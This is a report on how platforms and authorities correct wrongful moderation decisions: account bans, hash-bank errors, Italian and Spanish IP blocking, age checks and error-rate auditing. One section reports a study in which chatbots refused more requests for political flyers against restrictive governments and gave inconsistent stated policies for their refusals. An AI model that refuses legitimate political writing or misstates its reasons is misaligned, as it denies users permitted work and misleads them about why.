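The rule assumes that reviewers judge each appeal independently. If they all see the note "matched criminal organisation bank", they may all defer to it, and a bad entry could remain in use. A campaign of mass appeals cannot trigger the rule by itself, because only successful appeals count towards a pause. The rule works slowly when users rarely appeal. If users appeal one in five wrongful removals and win nine in ten of those appeals, the third success comes after about 17 wrongful removals.

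Once staff find that an entry is wrong, they should also reopen the appeals that failed. Five people lost appeals over the cartoon, and they had no way of knowing that 210 others had won.

### Databases shared with other companies

Correcting one company's bank may not be enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022), a US digital-rights group, noted in its comment on the cartoon case that Meta also takes part in a shared hash database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. CDT thought the cartoon was probably only in Meta's own bank, but could not tell whether Meta kept the two collections separate.

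If a company has shared a wrong hash, it should send a withdrawal with the same identifier and ask each recipient to confirm the deletion. Recipients should also check what their own software removed because of the hash, since the company that made the mistake cannot restore posts on another company's service and may not know they existed.

### The father who lost his Google account

Mistaken accusations of child abuse are especially hard to undo. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes the case of Mark, a father in San Francisco whose young son had a painful swelling on his penis in February 2021. Mark took photographs with his Android phone to track the problem, and the phone automatically copied them to Google's servers. His wife then called a nurse, who asked the family to send photographs before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed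 antibiotics and the boy recovered.

Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account. Its software had flagged the images as possible child abuse. Because they were new, the software relied on a predictive model rather than a match with a known image. According to the Times, a human moderator would then have reviewed them. Google reported Mark to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. Google employees also searched the rest of his family photographs, according to EFF.

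Mark lost his emails, contacts and photographs of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, which was on Google's phone service, so he could no longer receive the security codes for his other accounts. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal within days without giving a reason.

The police obtained everything in the account and concluded that "no crime occurred". The investigator had tried to reach Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked because of the ban. When Mark learned of the investigation in December 2021, he asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent, and the investigator replied that he could do nothing. Mark appealed again with the police report and lost. In 2022 Google told him that it would permanently delete the account. He considered suing, but decided it was not worth the $7,000 it might cost.

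A father in Houston, Cassio, went through much the same thing that week. The police cleared him too, but Google still refused to return his account.

Google defended both decisions, saying that its reviewers, who had advice from paediatricians, saw no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. They had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought was probably a family moment he had filmed one morning. The police had seen all the evidence, while Google had not interviewed the family or the doctor. A police decision does not settle whether someone broke a company's rules, and a company may reasonably be cautious about such images, but an official finding of innocence should at least lead to a fresh review by someone who took no part in the first one.

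Google could also have returned Mark's data without restoring his account. A company that no longer wants someone as a customer can still hand over their contacts, documents and undisputed photographs, and let them move their phone number to another provider.

According to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, neither father recovered his account, though one got back some of the data that Google had given to the police. A mother in Colorado got her account back after four months, once the Times had raised her case. Pixel Envy notes that this was well after Google says it should have deleted the data. In her case, at least, the account could still be restored, but she lacked a reviewer willing to reconsider.

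### Meta's wrongful bans in 2025 and 2026

Many Facebook and Instagram users have described similar accusations since 2025. David, a user from Aberdeen, lost his accounts on 4 June 2025 under Meta's child protection rules, and Meta rejected his appeal. Journalists raised his case on 3 July, and Meta restored his account and apologised within hours, Arise News reported. CTV News describes a shop owner with more than 5,000 followers and a 21-year-old from Texas who also regained their accounts only after the BBC contacted Meta's press office.

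Restoration did not always last. The BBC, as quoted by the technology news site Slashdot, reported that the shop owner's personal Instagram account was suspended again five minutes after its return. Another man appealed for a month, and a human moderator apparently checked his case in June and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked about his experience, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well.

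The complaints continued in 2026. Boston 25 News' *Back in Business* reports on a quilt designer who was locked out twice and a rise in complaints to the Massachusetts attorney general. *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) describes a Chicago-area mother who lost contact with a support group for her daughter's diabetes.

Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers, was accused of fraud in March. Meta rejected her appeal and told her that it would permanently delete her information and that she could not request another review, as quoted in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, a community organiser in New York, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material.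 She sent identity documents and contacted Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the New York Times intervened.

Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the Times had raised. Journalists also tend to hear from people with a good case, so these stories cannot show how common wrongful bans are. But Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) says the company automatically removed more than 4 million suspicious accounts in the previous year. If even 0.1% of those removals were wrong, Meta removed more than 4,000 accounts by mistake.

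The repeated bans suggest that Meta sometimes reversed a decision without removing whatever had caused it, perhaps an old score or a flagged photograph. Some may have had separate causes, since one influencer whose account was restored lost it again over copyright. To guard against both kinds of repeat ban, a platform should not count evidence towards another penalty once a reviewer has cleared it. For 30 days after restoring an account, it should also have a person check any new automatic ban before it takes effect, unless there is an immediate danger.

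### What restoration cannot bring back

Suppose a post would normally receive 16,000 views, half of them in the first six hours and half of the remaining views in each six-hour period after that. The platform removes it by mistake and restores it 24 hours later.

| Removed | Views before removal | Views lost | Views after return |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| After 6 hours | 8,000 | 7,500 | 500 |
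| After 12 hours | 12,000 | 3,750 | 250 |

A count of restored posts would show every row as a complete success. Restoring the first post after two hours would have cut the loss to about 3,300 views, so the time to restoration is a better measure of the damage than the number of restorations.

Lost income is harder to trace. A dressmaker whose account is restored after a month has lost a month of orders, and some customers will have found another shop. A user's reputation can suffer even when the platform keeps the accusation private. Cassio was buying a house when Google disabled his email, and his mortgage broker became suspicious when he asked to switch to another address.

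A platform cannot take back a report to the police, and officers may already have searched the person's messages and location history, as they did with Mark's. But the platform can send a correction to everyone who received the report. NCMEC's staff add new abuse images to a database that technology companies use for scanning, so the correction should ask NCMEC to check whether the wrongly reported image is in it. Mark's wife deleted the photographs from her own phone because she feared that Apple might flag her too.

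### Renewed distribution and compensation

A platform can relaunch a restored post by showing it as though it were new. In the example above, suppose public interest in the subject halves in a day, and the rest of the decline in views occurs because the feed ranks new posts higher. Relaunching the post after 24 hours would then bring about 8,000 views instead of 1,000. If the post advertised a march that had already happened, relaunching it would bring almost none.

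Relaunching a post also takes space from other people's posts, and a platform may not want to promote something just because its rules allow it. Some users would rather not draw attention to an old dispute. The fairest approach is to offer the relaunch to users whose posts lost much of their audience, and to treat each relaunched post like any new post from the same account.

Compensation can cover some of the lost income. The DSA lets users seek it for losses caused when a platform breaches its duties, but a wrong decision is not necessarily a breach. Small claims are also rarely worth pursuing. Danny Mekić won $1.87 from X, and Mark would have had to spend thousands of dollars before winning anything.

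A platform could instead pay by formula. For example, it could refund any subscription or advertising fees for the period of a wrongful ban, and pay business users their average daily earnings through the service from the fourth day after they appealed. A shop that earned $100 a day and waited 29 days after appealing would receive $2,600. Because the earnings payment depends on the delay after the appeal, the platform could still act quickly against a suspected threat without paying for every honest mistake, but it would lose money if its review was slow.

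The formula gives platforms a reason to admit fewer mistakes, because they pay for the ones they admit. An outside dispute body would therefore need to decide contested claims. Compensation also does little for a user who wants their name cleared. That user needs a letter stating that the platform made a mistake and that the user did not break the rule.

### A checklist and a restoration drill

A platform is ready to reverse its decisions if it can answer yes to these questions:

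- Does it keep hidden items and accounts, complete, until the time to appeal and any open case have ended?
- Can staff see which rule, model and bank entry produced a decision?
- Does reversing a decision recalculate every later penalty, including those on linked accounts?
- Do repeated successful appeals pause a bank entry automatically, even if nobody reads the alert?
- Do people who never appealed get their copies back?
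- Can staff withdraw a hash, a training label or a police report and confirm that the recipient has acted?
- Can a banned user download their own data?

An auditor should test the answers with a drill:

1. The auditor opens a test account with posts, comments, followers, unusual privacy settings and a second, linked account, and records all of it.
2. Platform staff wrongly remove a harmless picture using their normal tools and add it to an isolated test bank. They let the strike, suspension and linked ban follow. Nothing goes to the police or to a live shared database.
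3. Other test accounts post three copies of the picture, one of them with a caption that breaks the rules.
4. The auditor appeals through the public form. At least once a year, the auditor waits until the last week of the appeal period, to find out whether the platform deletes anything too early.
5. After winning, the auditor compares both accounts with the original record and notes how long each part took to return. Two of the copies should come back automatically, and the third should go to a reviewer.
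6. The auditor posts the picture again and watches for a week to see whether the software removes it.

Staff may handle a drill more carefully than an ordinary case, so the auditor should also check a random sample of real appeals that users won in the previous quarter for leftover strikes, suspensions and bank entries. If a sample of 60 cases has none, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than one reversal in 20 leaves any of these in place. If even one user still has a penalty for a restored post, staff should find out which step failed and search for everyone else it affected.

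## Correcting website blocks, search removals and age checks

When a platform removes a post, the person who wrote it usually has an account, a notice and a complaint form. Someone trying to visit a blocked website has none of these and often sees only an error message. The site's owner may live abroad and learn of the block weeks later, from a customer who could not reach the site.

### Italy's 30-minute blocks

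An internet provider can block a site by its domain name or by its IP address, the number that other computers use to reach it. Blocking the domain name normally affects only one site, but blocking the IP address affects every site that uses it, and hosting companies often put thousands of customers on a single address.

Piracy Shield, Italy's system against pirated broadcasts of football and other live events, blocks domain names and IP addresses. A rightsholder enters them with evidence of piracy, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, describes how the system worked when it started in early 2024. It stored the evidence, but neither the communications regulator, AGCOM, nor the providers assessed it before the block took effect. The system had no procedure for unblocking. In February 2024, a single entry cut Italy off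 from more than 40,000 sites because the address belonged to Cloudflare, a company that delivers other people's websites.

The deadline for blocking is short because a block imposed after the match ends is useless to the broadcaster. AGCOM's *Resolution No 209/25/CONS* (2025) cites a European Commission recommendation that rightsholders have remedies that work during the broadcast.

On Saturday 19 October 2024, the sports broadcaster DAZN reported a domain name that Google Drive uses to deliver files. Google Drive and YouTube became unreachable in Italy for several hours. Some users still had trouble the next day because networks kept using stored answers to earlier address lookups. People who tried to open their files landed on a blocking page, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Blackout in Italy After Another Major Anti-Piracy Blunder*. Four days later, AGCOM's *Diffida a DAZN e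 richiamo a tutti i soggetti obbligati* (2024) warned the broadcaster to take the greatest care with its requests and evidence, and threatened further measures only if it failed to do so.

Italy had adopted its first unblocking procedure 12 days before the Google Drive block. Under that law, owners who showed that their site was doing nothing illegal could have the block lifted within five days. The same law allowed rightsholders to report addresses used "predominantly" for piracy, without defining the word. In July 2025, AGCOM adopted more detailed rules:

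- Rightsholders must not report addresses with a high risk of blocking innocent sites, and can lose access to the system if they break its rules.
- The page that replaces a blocked site must explain how to complain.
- Those who receive a blocking order have ten days to complain. Other people with a sufficient interest have ten days from when they actually learn that the block lacks a legal basis.
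- The block stays in place during the complaint, which AGCOM's board must decide within ten days.
- When the providers' blocking systems reach capacity, AGCOM orders them to release entries more than six months old.

Allowing third parties to complain is an improvement, but the board has ten days to decide whether a block was wrong, while a provider has half an hour to impose it. Under the six-month rule, old entries stay blocked as long as there is room for them, so blocks don't automatically expire after six months.

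On 17 July 2026, an administrative court in Rome rejected Cloudflare's challenge to the whole system and upheld a €14 million fine against the company, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. Cloudflare said it would appeal.

### Blocks that outlast the pirates

AGCOM does not publish its blocklist, so Sommese and colleagues worked from a leaked copy, which they checked against two official or industry lookup pages. By June 2025 the list held 10,918 IP addresses, and providers were still blocking 98.6% of them. The researchers found 7,114 domains that Piracy Shield had never targeted but that shared a blocked address or depended on one. Of the 1,931 that still responded, 510 had nothing to do with streaming, including the sites of a car mechanic, a nunnery and a telehealth mission.

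Domains caught this way stayed blocked for about 320 days on average. Including blocks that AGCOM had already lifted would probably lower this average, but most of the blocks counted had not ended yet, so their full durations will be longer.

A company can rent a blocked address without knowing about the block. A Portuguese hosting company rented one that Piracy Shield had blocked months earlier, and in May 2024 its customers had 16 days of disruption. The company noticed the problem only when emails to Italy stopped arriving. It asked for and received a different address, but did not learn that the first was blocked until researchers contacted it. The researchers also counted 453 addresses whose owners had started leasing them out after the block. All but two were still on the block list, so later tenants could have the same problem.

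Meanwhile, many pirates had switched to other addresses. Of 6,630 blocked domains the team could track, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that was not on the list. Keeping an old address blocked therefore helps the broadcaster little and may seriously harm whoever uses it next.

Since 2025, AGCOM has offered a page where anyone can check whether a site is blocked, but it helps only people who already suspect a block. The regulator is divided. One of its commissioners called for the system to be suspended after the early mistakes, and *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (Vitale, 2026) reports that a commissioner has disputed the official figures.

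### Spain's matchday blocks

Spanish providers block far more sites than Italian ones, but for much less time. In December 2024 a Barcelona commercial court ordered the Spanish providers to block IP addresses that carried pirated matches of LaLiga, the Spanish football league. Earlier orders had also covered blocking by domain name, but this one concentrated on IP addresses, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fighting online piracy in 2025*.

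The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, analysed tests that volunteers ran in Spain from January to June 2026. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* found that over 550,000 of 9.2 million domains became fully or partly unreachable at some point during matches. Within a single hour, providers could cut off more than 400,000 domains by blocking between 4 and 20 IP addresses. The affected sites included those of Amnesty International in Ireland, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo.

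Cloudflare partly sponsored the research, and LaLiga disputes its method. OONI identified blocked addresses and looked up which domains used them, rather than trying to load each site from Spain. Its total includes some actual pirate sites, but most of the gaps in its data would make the count too low. LaLiga also argues that Cloudflare shelters pirates by failing to enforce its own terms, and so shares responsibility for what happens to its other customers. Even if Cloudflare does share responsibility, that does not help people trying to read Amnesty's website.

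Spanish providers usually lift the blocks soon after the match. In half a year, OONI recorded 144 hours in which Telefónica's network blocked more than 400,000 domains, or at least 57.6 million domain-hours. In Italy, 7,114 affected domains at 320 days each come to about 55 million domain-hours. The comparison is very rough, since the periods differ and many of these domains have few visitors, but it suggests that briefly blocking a heavily shared address can do as much damage as a long block of one that few sites share.

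Third parties in Spain have had little success in getting blocks corrected. Carles Enric, who owns an affected site, complained to LaLiga, which suggested that he contact Cloudflare. He then tried Vodafone, which replied that there was no "effective, guaranteed or mandatory mechanism" to prevent collateral damage or to tell users the real reason for a block, according to Insider Sport (2026).

Cloudflare and RootedCON, a cybersecurity association, asked the Barcelona court to annul its order. In March 2025 the judge refused because they had presented no evidence of damage, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga's Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*. RootedCON then went to the Constitutional Court, which declined on 27 November 2026 to hear the case because it lacked special constitutional significance, as LaLiga's announcement, quoted in Europa Press' *El Tribunal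 Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo* (2026), correctly says. Van der Sar's *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* points out that the court therefore never considered whether the blocks are lawful.

Politicians may still intervene. A parliamentary committee rejected a non-binding proposal to end IP blocking in October 2025, but by June 2026 Congress wanted to ban the blocks, according to Bustos (2026) in *Tebas tiene coartada para seguir bloqueando internet durante el Mundial*. The blocks still resumed with the new season, and in November they made the support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet service, unreachable.

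### *Kharitonov*, *Telekabel* and access to a court

Two European judgments give website owners and readers better arguments than the Spanish courts have so far accepted. In one case, Vladimir Kharitonov discovered in December 2012 that the Russian authorities had blocked his news site about electronic publishing because it shared an IP address with a collection of cannabis-themed stories. The Russian courts upheld the block without examining its effect on his site.

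In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Kharitonov's rights to freedom of expression and an effective remedy. Officials had blocked an IP address that his website shared with a site that broke the rules. Russian law did not require them to check whether other sites used the address before blocking it, and it did not protect Kharitonov even though he had broken no rule and had no control over the other site.

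The other judgment, *UPC Telekabel* (C-314/12), comes from the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian internet provider objected to an order to block a film piracy site because the order left the choice of method to the provider. In 2014 the Court allowed such orders. Among its conditions were that the provider must not unnecessarily deprive users of lawful information, and that users must be able to assert their rights in court once they know what the provider has done. The second condition is of little use to users if nobody publishes the list of blocked sites.

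Spain could argue that its blocks differ from Russia's because a court authorised them, they last only hours, and the same court considered third parties' objections. Italy could point to its complaint procedure. But neither country clearly meets the standard in *Kharitonov* when its providers block an IP address that anyone could have found to be shared. The Spanish judge also put the burden of proof on the people with the least information by demanding evidence of damage, whereas *Freedman* put it on the censor. OONI's measurements now supply much of the evidence that was missing in March 2025. RootedCON has mentioned going to the European Court of Human Rights as a possible next step but has not said whether it will.

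### Library filters and unblocking on request

The US Supreme Court once upheld a law that made filters a condition of federal funding for internet access in public libraries, largely because people could have the filters switched off. The filters had to block obscene images and child abuse material for everyone, and images harmful to minors when a minor was using the computer. Filters at the time also mistakenly blocked a lot of lawful material, including some with no sexual content.

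In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), six justices upheld the law without a majority opinion. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four of them, thought the concern about wrongful blocks was resolved because a patron only had to ask a librarian to disable the filter. The other two votes depended more heavily on this point. Justice Kennedy saw little to dispute if librarians would unblock material for adults "without significant delay", but he left room for a new challenge if some libraries could not. Justice Breyer compared the request to asking for a book from closed stacks.

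Justice Stevens replied in dissent that patrons would not know what the filter was blocking, so they could not tell whether it was worth asking for access. Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, pointed out that the law permitted librarians to unblock sites but did not require them to. The trial court had also found that unblocking could take days, especially in small branches.

A library can meet Souter's objection by adopting a firm rule for unblocking sites and measuring how long staff take to do it. Stevens's objection is harder to meet because faster unblocking does not help patrons who never ask. A block page could name the site and its category and give adults a button to continue. This would help patrons who follow a link to the site, but not those whose search results omit it.

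### Search removals

When a search engine drops a page, its owner may notice only that fewer people visit, and readers see other results in its place.

Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without outcomes for late 2025, but this total cannot be treated as a count of disputed removals. Maynard's figure has no breakdown by subject, and it comes from a column that mixes complaints submitted with complaints decided. It could include complaints from site owners contesting spam penalties, copyright holders whose requests Google refused, and people who wanted a result about themselves taken down.

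The missing outcomes still matter because there are so many of them. If Google decided all of its complaints and reversed none of the disputed decisions, the combined reversal rate for very large platforms would fall from 39.1% to 28%. If it reversed all of them, the rate would rise to 56%. Nobody outside Google can tell the true rate within this range, or whether site owners' complaints succeed more often than those from people who want their pages removed.

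Telling a website's owner about a search removal can defeat its purpose. EU law lets people ask a search engine to stop showing certain results for their name, such as an old story about a minor conviction. Google used to tell site owners which pages it had delisted. In 2020, Sweden's data protection authority objected that an owner could then publish the same page at a new address. But a newspaper that isn't told can't argue that the story still matters to the public. In 2014, European regulators had accepted that a search engine might contact the publisher before deciding a particularly difficult request. This is a partial solution, because it lets the publisher comment before the decision and limits disclosure to the cases that need it.

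### Adults whom software mistakes for children

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. A platform that doesn't risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million. There is no matching fine for shutting out an adult, so a cautious company will accept many wrongful refusals to avoid letting in someone under 16.

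Even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes. Suppose a platform scans a million accounts, 5% of which belong to children under 16. Its software finds 90% of these children and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The platform then disables 45,000 accounts correctly and 19,000 by mistake, so about 30% of the disabled accounts belong to people who are old enough to have them.

A user wrongly judged to be too young has to prove their age to regain access. The Australian law lets platforms ask for government identification only if they also offer a reasonable alternative. When the law took effect, Meta let users submit either an identity document or a video selfie, from which software estimates their age, through an outside company called Yoti. The selfie is a useful second check because it uses different evidence from the first check, which may have relied on the user's friends and posts.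 But it works least well for people close to the age limit. A 16-year-old who looks younger may fail both checks and have no driving licence to prove their age.

The law requires platforms to destroy the information they collect for an age check once it has served its purpose. Meta told teenagers that they could download their content, such as old photographs and messages, before losing access, and that it would still be there when they turned 16. The law does not expressly require other platforms to do the same. If a platform deletes accounts promptly, a 30-year-old wrongly judged to be under 16 could therefore prove their age and still be unable to recover their account.

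OpenAI took a milder approach when it introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the account's age, the usual hours of use and the user's stated age. If the prediction is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT limits some content, including graphic violence and sexual role play. The user keeps the account and its conversations. An adult can remove the limits by confirming their age through Persona, another outside company, typically with a selfie.

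A wrong prediction therefore does most adults little harm while they wait. It may do more harm to a crime novelist or a nurse, and Stevens's objection applies to them too. Someone who gets a vaguer answer than usual may never realize that a guess about their age caused it. ChatGPT could address this by mentioning the age setting whenever that setting changes an answer.

### Reviewing a chatbot's refusal

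Chatbots also limit what people can find out or write by refusing requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial language models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI by asking them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests targeting governments that restrict speech and 14% of those targeting more permissive governments. Suzor explains in *An Export We Don't Want* that the restrictive group consisted of Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the permissive group of Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

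Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to write them against the Thai king or China's leader, according to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). The Board sent its requests from Australia to servers mostly in the United States, so local law in Thailand or China does not explain the refusals.

When the Board asked for opinions about governments instead of flyers, the refusal rates did not differ significantly. The Board also used few prompts, and newer versions have since replaced some of the models it tested. It could not identify the cause of the gap. Training data, safety training and deliberate rules could each produce the same pattern. A model may also have learned to refuse requests that could endanger the user, since protesters in some of these countries risk prison. In that case, it could write the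 flyer and add a warning instead.

An appeal to a person makes little sense for a single flyer, because the user can rephrase the request, try another chatbot or write the text unaided within minutes. A reviewer would also learn very little from a single refusal. If the two groups of requests were otherwise alike, about 14 of every 34 refusals concerning restrictive governments would have happened anyway, and a reviewer could not tell whether a particular refusal was one of those 14 or one of the other 20.

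The company can find the problem by sending the same request many times, changing only the country and the leader's name, and comparing the refusals. If they differ, staff can change the model's instructions or training and run the test again. Reversing the decision this way corrects the model for everyone, so it is more like removing a bad entry from a hash bank than restoring one post.

The Board also wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer. Models cannot be relied on to provide this notice. Some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about a leader in a permissive country. The company should base the notice on its own records, which can show whether a separate filter or a written rule stopped the answer. If neither did, the company should, to be accurate, give no reason and offer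 the user a second attempt and a way to report the refusal.

### Minimum safeguards

Every block should have an expiry date, because addresses change hands. Suppose 5% of blocked addresses pass to an innocent new customer each month. About 0.2% of blocks would then affect the wrong person after one day, 26% after six months and 42% after 320 days. A block on live sport can end with the broadcast. For other material, whoever requested the block should have to show at regular intervals that the address still carries it.

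An expiry date does not justify blocking a heavily shared address. OONI cites a paper from the EU's intellectual property office that recommends against blocking addresses known to host many sites, but accepts that blocking an IP address may be the only practical option when a host refuses to cooperate or a pirate service uses no domain name. In those cases, the rightsholder should at least have to look up who else uses the address and tell the court or regulator before asking for the block.

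The authority should also publish what it blocks, with the date, the legal basis, the party that requested the block and the expiry date. Pirates can already find out what is blocked by testing their streams from Italy. If AGCOM still fears that a list would help them evade the blocks, it could publish each entry when the match ends, which would remove most of the remaining risk. Lists of child abuse sites have to stay secret, so an independent auditor should check them for mistakes.

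Site owners and readers need a contact with the authority to lift a block. The contact should be on duty whenever new blocks take effect, which for football streams means weekend evenings, and people should be able to write without an account or a lawyer. If an owner shows that a blocked address is shared, the block should end at once, and the rightsholder can then argue for restoring it. People locked out by an age check need the same kind of contact, through a form they can use without passing the check.

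Finally, the authority should test whether unblocking works. It can block a harmless site of its own, lift the block, and measure how long it takes before the site loads again on every network. The test should continue until readers can reach the site, because Google Drive's users still had trouble the day after the block officially ended. Providers can shorten this delay by marking the diverted address as valid for only a few minutes, so that other computers soon look up the real one. A platform that checks ages can run a similar test with adult volunteers. It can disable their accounts as if they were children, then record how long they take to get back in and whether their photographs are still there.

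## Measuring how often the system is wrong

A platform can correct every mistake its users complain about and still not know how many mistakes it makes in total. Most platforms can easily calculate a reversal rate, which is the share of decided appeals in which they change the original decision. The error rate, by contrast, is the share of all restrictions that were wrong, including those nobody contested.

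### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Meta removed 23.8 million Facebook posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Users contested about 9% of these removals and won 35% of the time, so Meta restored 3.3% of the removed posts. The error rate was about 3.3% if all uncontested removals were correct, and about 35% if they were wrong as often as the contested ones.

Nor are the people who complain typical. The shares below are approximate because some complaints concern earlier removals.

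| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share contested | Share of complaints that succeeded | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Cybersecurity, such as malicious links | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Fraud and deception | 0.6 million | 24% | 54% | 13% |

Users contested only about one cybersecurity removal in 38, but nearly always won when they did. The complaint figures don't show whether the other 1.5 million removed posts include many harmless links or hardly any. A platform can also lower its reversal rate by rejecting more appeals, without making its removals any more accurate.

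### Successful appeals as a lower bound

Agarwal and colleagues at Meta propose using appeals to establish a minimum number of errors instead of estimating the total. If a platform concedes that 47,000 removals were wrong, it made at least 47,000 mistakes, even if few people appealed or those who did were unusual.

The platform can compare this minimum with its error budget, the largest share of wrongful removals it has said it will accept. Let D be the number of removals, R the number reversed on appeal, e the share of reversals that were not true corrections, and b the error budget. The platform missed its target if

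(1 − e) × R/D > b.

In the paper's illustration, a platform makes one million removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has an error budget of 3%. If all the reversals were true corrections, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so the platform exceeded its budget. It could have stayed within budget only if at least 17,000 of the reversals, or about 36.2%, were something else, such as goodwill gestures or reviewers' mistakes. The platform can reach this finding before all appeals are decided, because later appeals cannot change it once there are more than 30,000 true corrections.

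The argument rests on four assumptions:

- **The same removals.** Every reversal concerns one of the million removals, and the platform counts it only once.
- **The same question.** The second reviewer saw the same evidence and context as the first decision-maker, and applied the same version of the rule just as strictly.
- **A real error.** The reversal corrects a mistake, apart from the share of exceptions that e allows for.
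- **A prior target.** The platform set the budget before it saw the results, and meant it to apply to this batch of removals and not to a long-run average.

The second assumption excludes many good appeals. If a charity wins by sending in its registration number, the platform has made a new decision on new evidence. To apply the check properly, staff therefore have to record why they reversed each decision.

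The first assumption is the most likely to fail. A log of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts that engineers restored in bulk after they withdrew a faulty classifier. Agarwal and colleagues advise checking for such a mismatch before concluding that moderation was poor.

The paper is purely theoretical and does not test the method on any platform's records. The method also cannot show that a system works well. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can never exceed a 3% budget, however bad the decisions are. The paper proposes that platforms report such a result as "uninformative". The method gives less protection to groups that rarely appeal, and it cannot detect discrimination.

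User reports can set a similar limit on recall, the share of violating posts that the system caught. Suppose the same platform missed 140,000 violating posts and removed them only after confirming users' reports. It made at most 953,000 correct removals, so its recall was at most 953,000 ÷ (953,000 + 140,000), or 87.2%, and it can't have met a target of 95%. This limit holds only if the million removals include every violating post of that kind that any of the platform's tools or teams removed. Otherwise, the true recall could be higher.

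### Auditing a random sample

When successful appeals stay within the error budget, only a sample can show what happened to everyone else:

1. Staff define the population, for example all German posts removed as hate speech in one quarter, and list every decision in it.
2. They draw cases at random from the whole list, including those nobody appealed.
3. They mix in posts that the software left up, so that reviewers cannot guess its verdict.
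4. Two reviewers judge each case separately, and a third settles disagreements.
5. The platform publishes the share of removals that were correct, with the margin of error, and restores the posts it finds it wrongly removed.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company already labels samples of removed content in several languages and reports the results as a 95% range. Two people may review a case, with a third to break ties. The measurement covers most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement.

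The number of cases depends on the precision (p) that staff expect and the margin of error (m) they will accept. For 95% confidence, they need about

1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

With p at 0.90 and m at 0.01, the required sample is about 3,460 cases. To get the same margin for each of the EU's 24 official languages, an audit has to draw 24 separate samples.

| Margin of error | Cases for one population | Cases for 24 languages |
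|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 3,460 | 83,000 |
| 2 points | 860 | 20,700 |
| 3 points | 380 | 9,200 |
| 5 points | 140 | 3,300 |

The size of the platform hardly affects the sample size needed, since 3,460 cases give about as precise an estimate for a billion removals as for a million. Very small populations need fewer cases, such as about 1,270 for a language with only 2,000 removals.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. Reviewers also make mistakes, and these distort the estimate most when the system is rarely wrong. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 removals are wrong, and reviewers misjudge 2% of cases. They will correctly identify 98 of the wrongful removals but also label 198 correct removals as wrong. The measured error rate is then about 3%, three times the true rate.

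If auditors misread a rule the same way the software does, they miss the resulting errors. Meta announced in March 2026 that it was using AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its services, so people should check some of that AI's labels for mistakes that the moderation software also makes.

Finding misses takes far more work because violations are rare among posts left up. If one such post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 3,460 will contain about three or four violations. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) showed through simulations that stratified sampling reduces the work. A classifier first groups the posts by how likely they are to break the rule. Reviewers then label more posts from the suspicious groups, and staff weight each group's result by the group's true size.

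Suppose a million posts left up contain 1,000 violations, and 800 of these are among 20,000 posts that a classifier marked as suspicious. Reviewing a random 1,000 of the suspicious posts should turn up about 40 violations, whereas reviewing a random 1,000 of the full million should turn up about one. Reviewers still have to sample the other 980,000 posts to learn about violations the classifier missed.

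A platform could also compare its audit with its appeals and raise an alarm if reversals exceed the highest number of errors the audit allows. Agarwal and colleagues explain why this alarm does not measure the quality of moderation. If wrongful removals rise from 3% to 10%, a sound audit will record the rise, and the alarm's threshold will rise with it. An alarm therefore usually means that the audit or the records are faulty, which is useful to know, but the absence of an alarm does not show whether moderation has become worse.

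### What eight platforms reported

Outsiders mostly depend on what platforms publish. The DSA requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation and to send their statements of reasons to a public EU database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the new common template for the reports as a way to check them against the database at scale.

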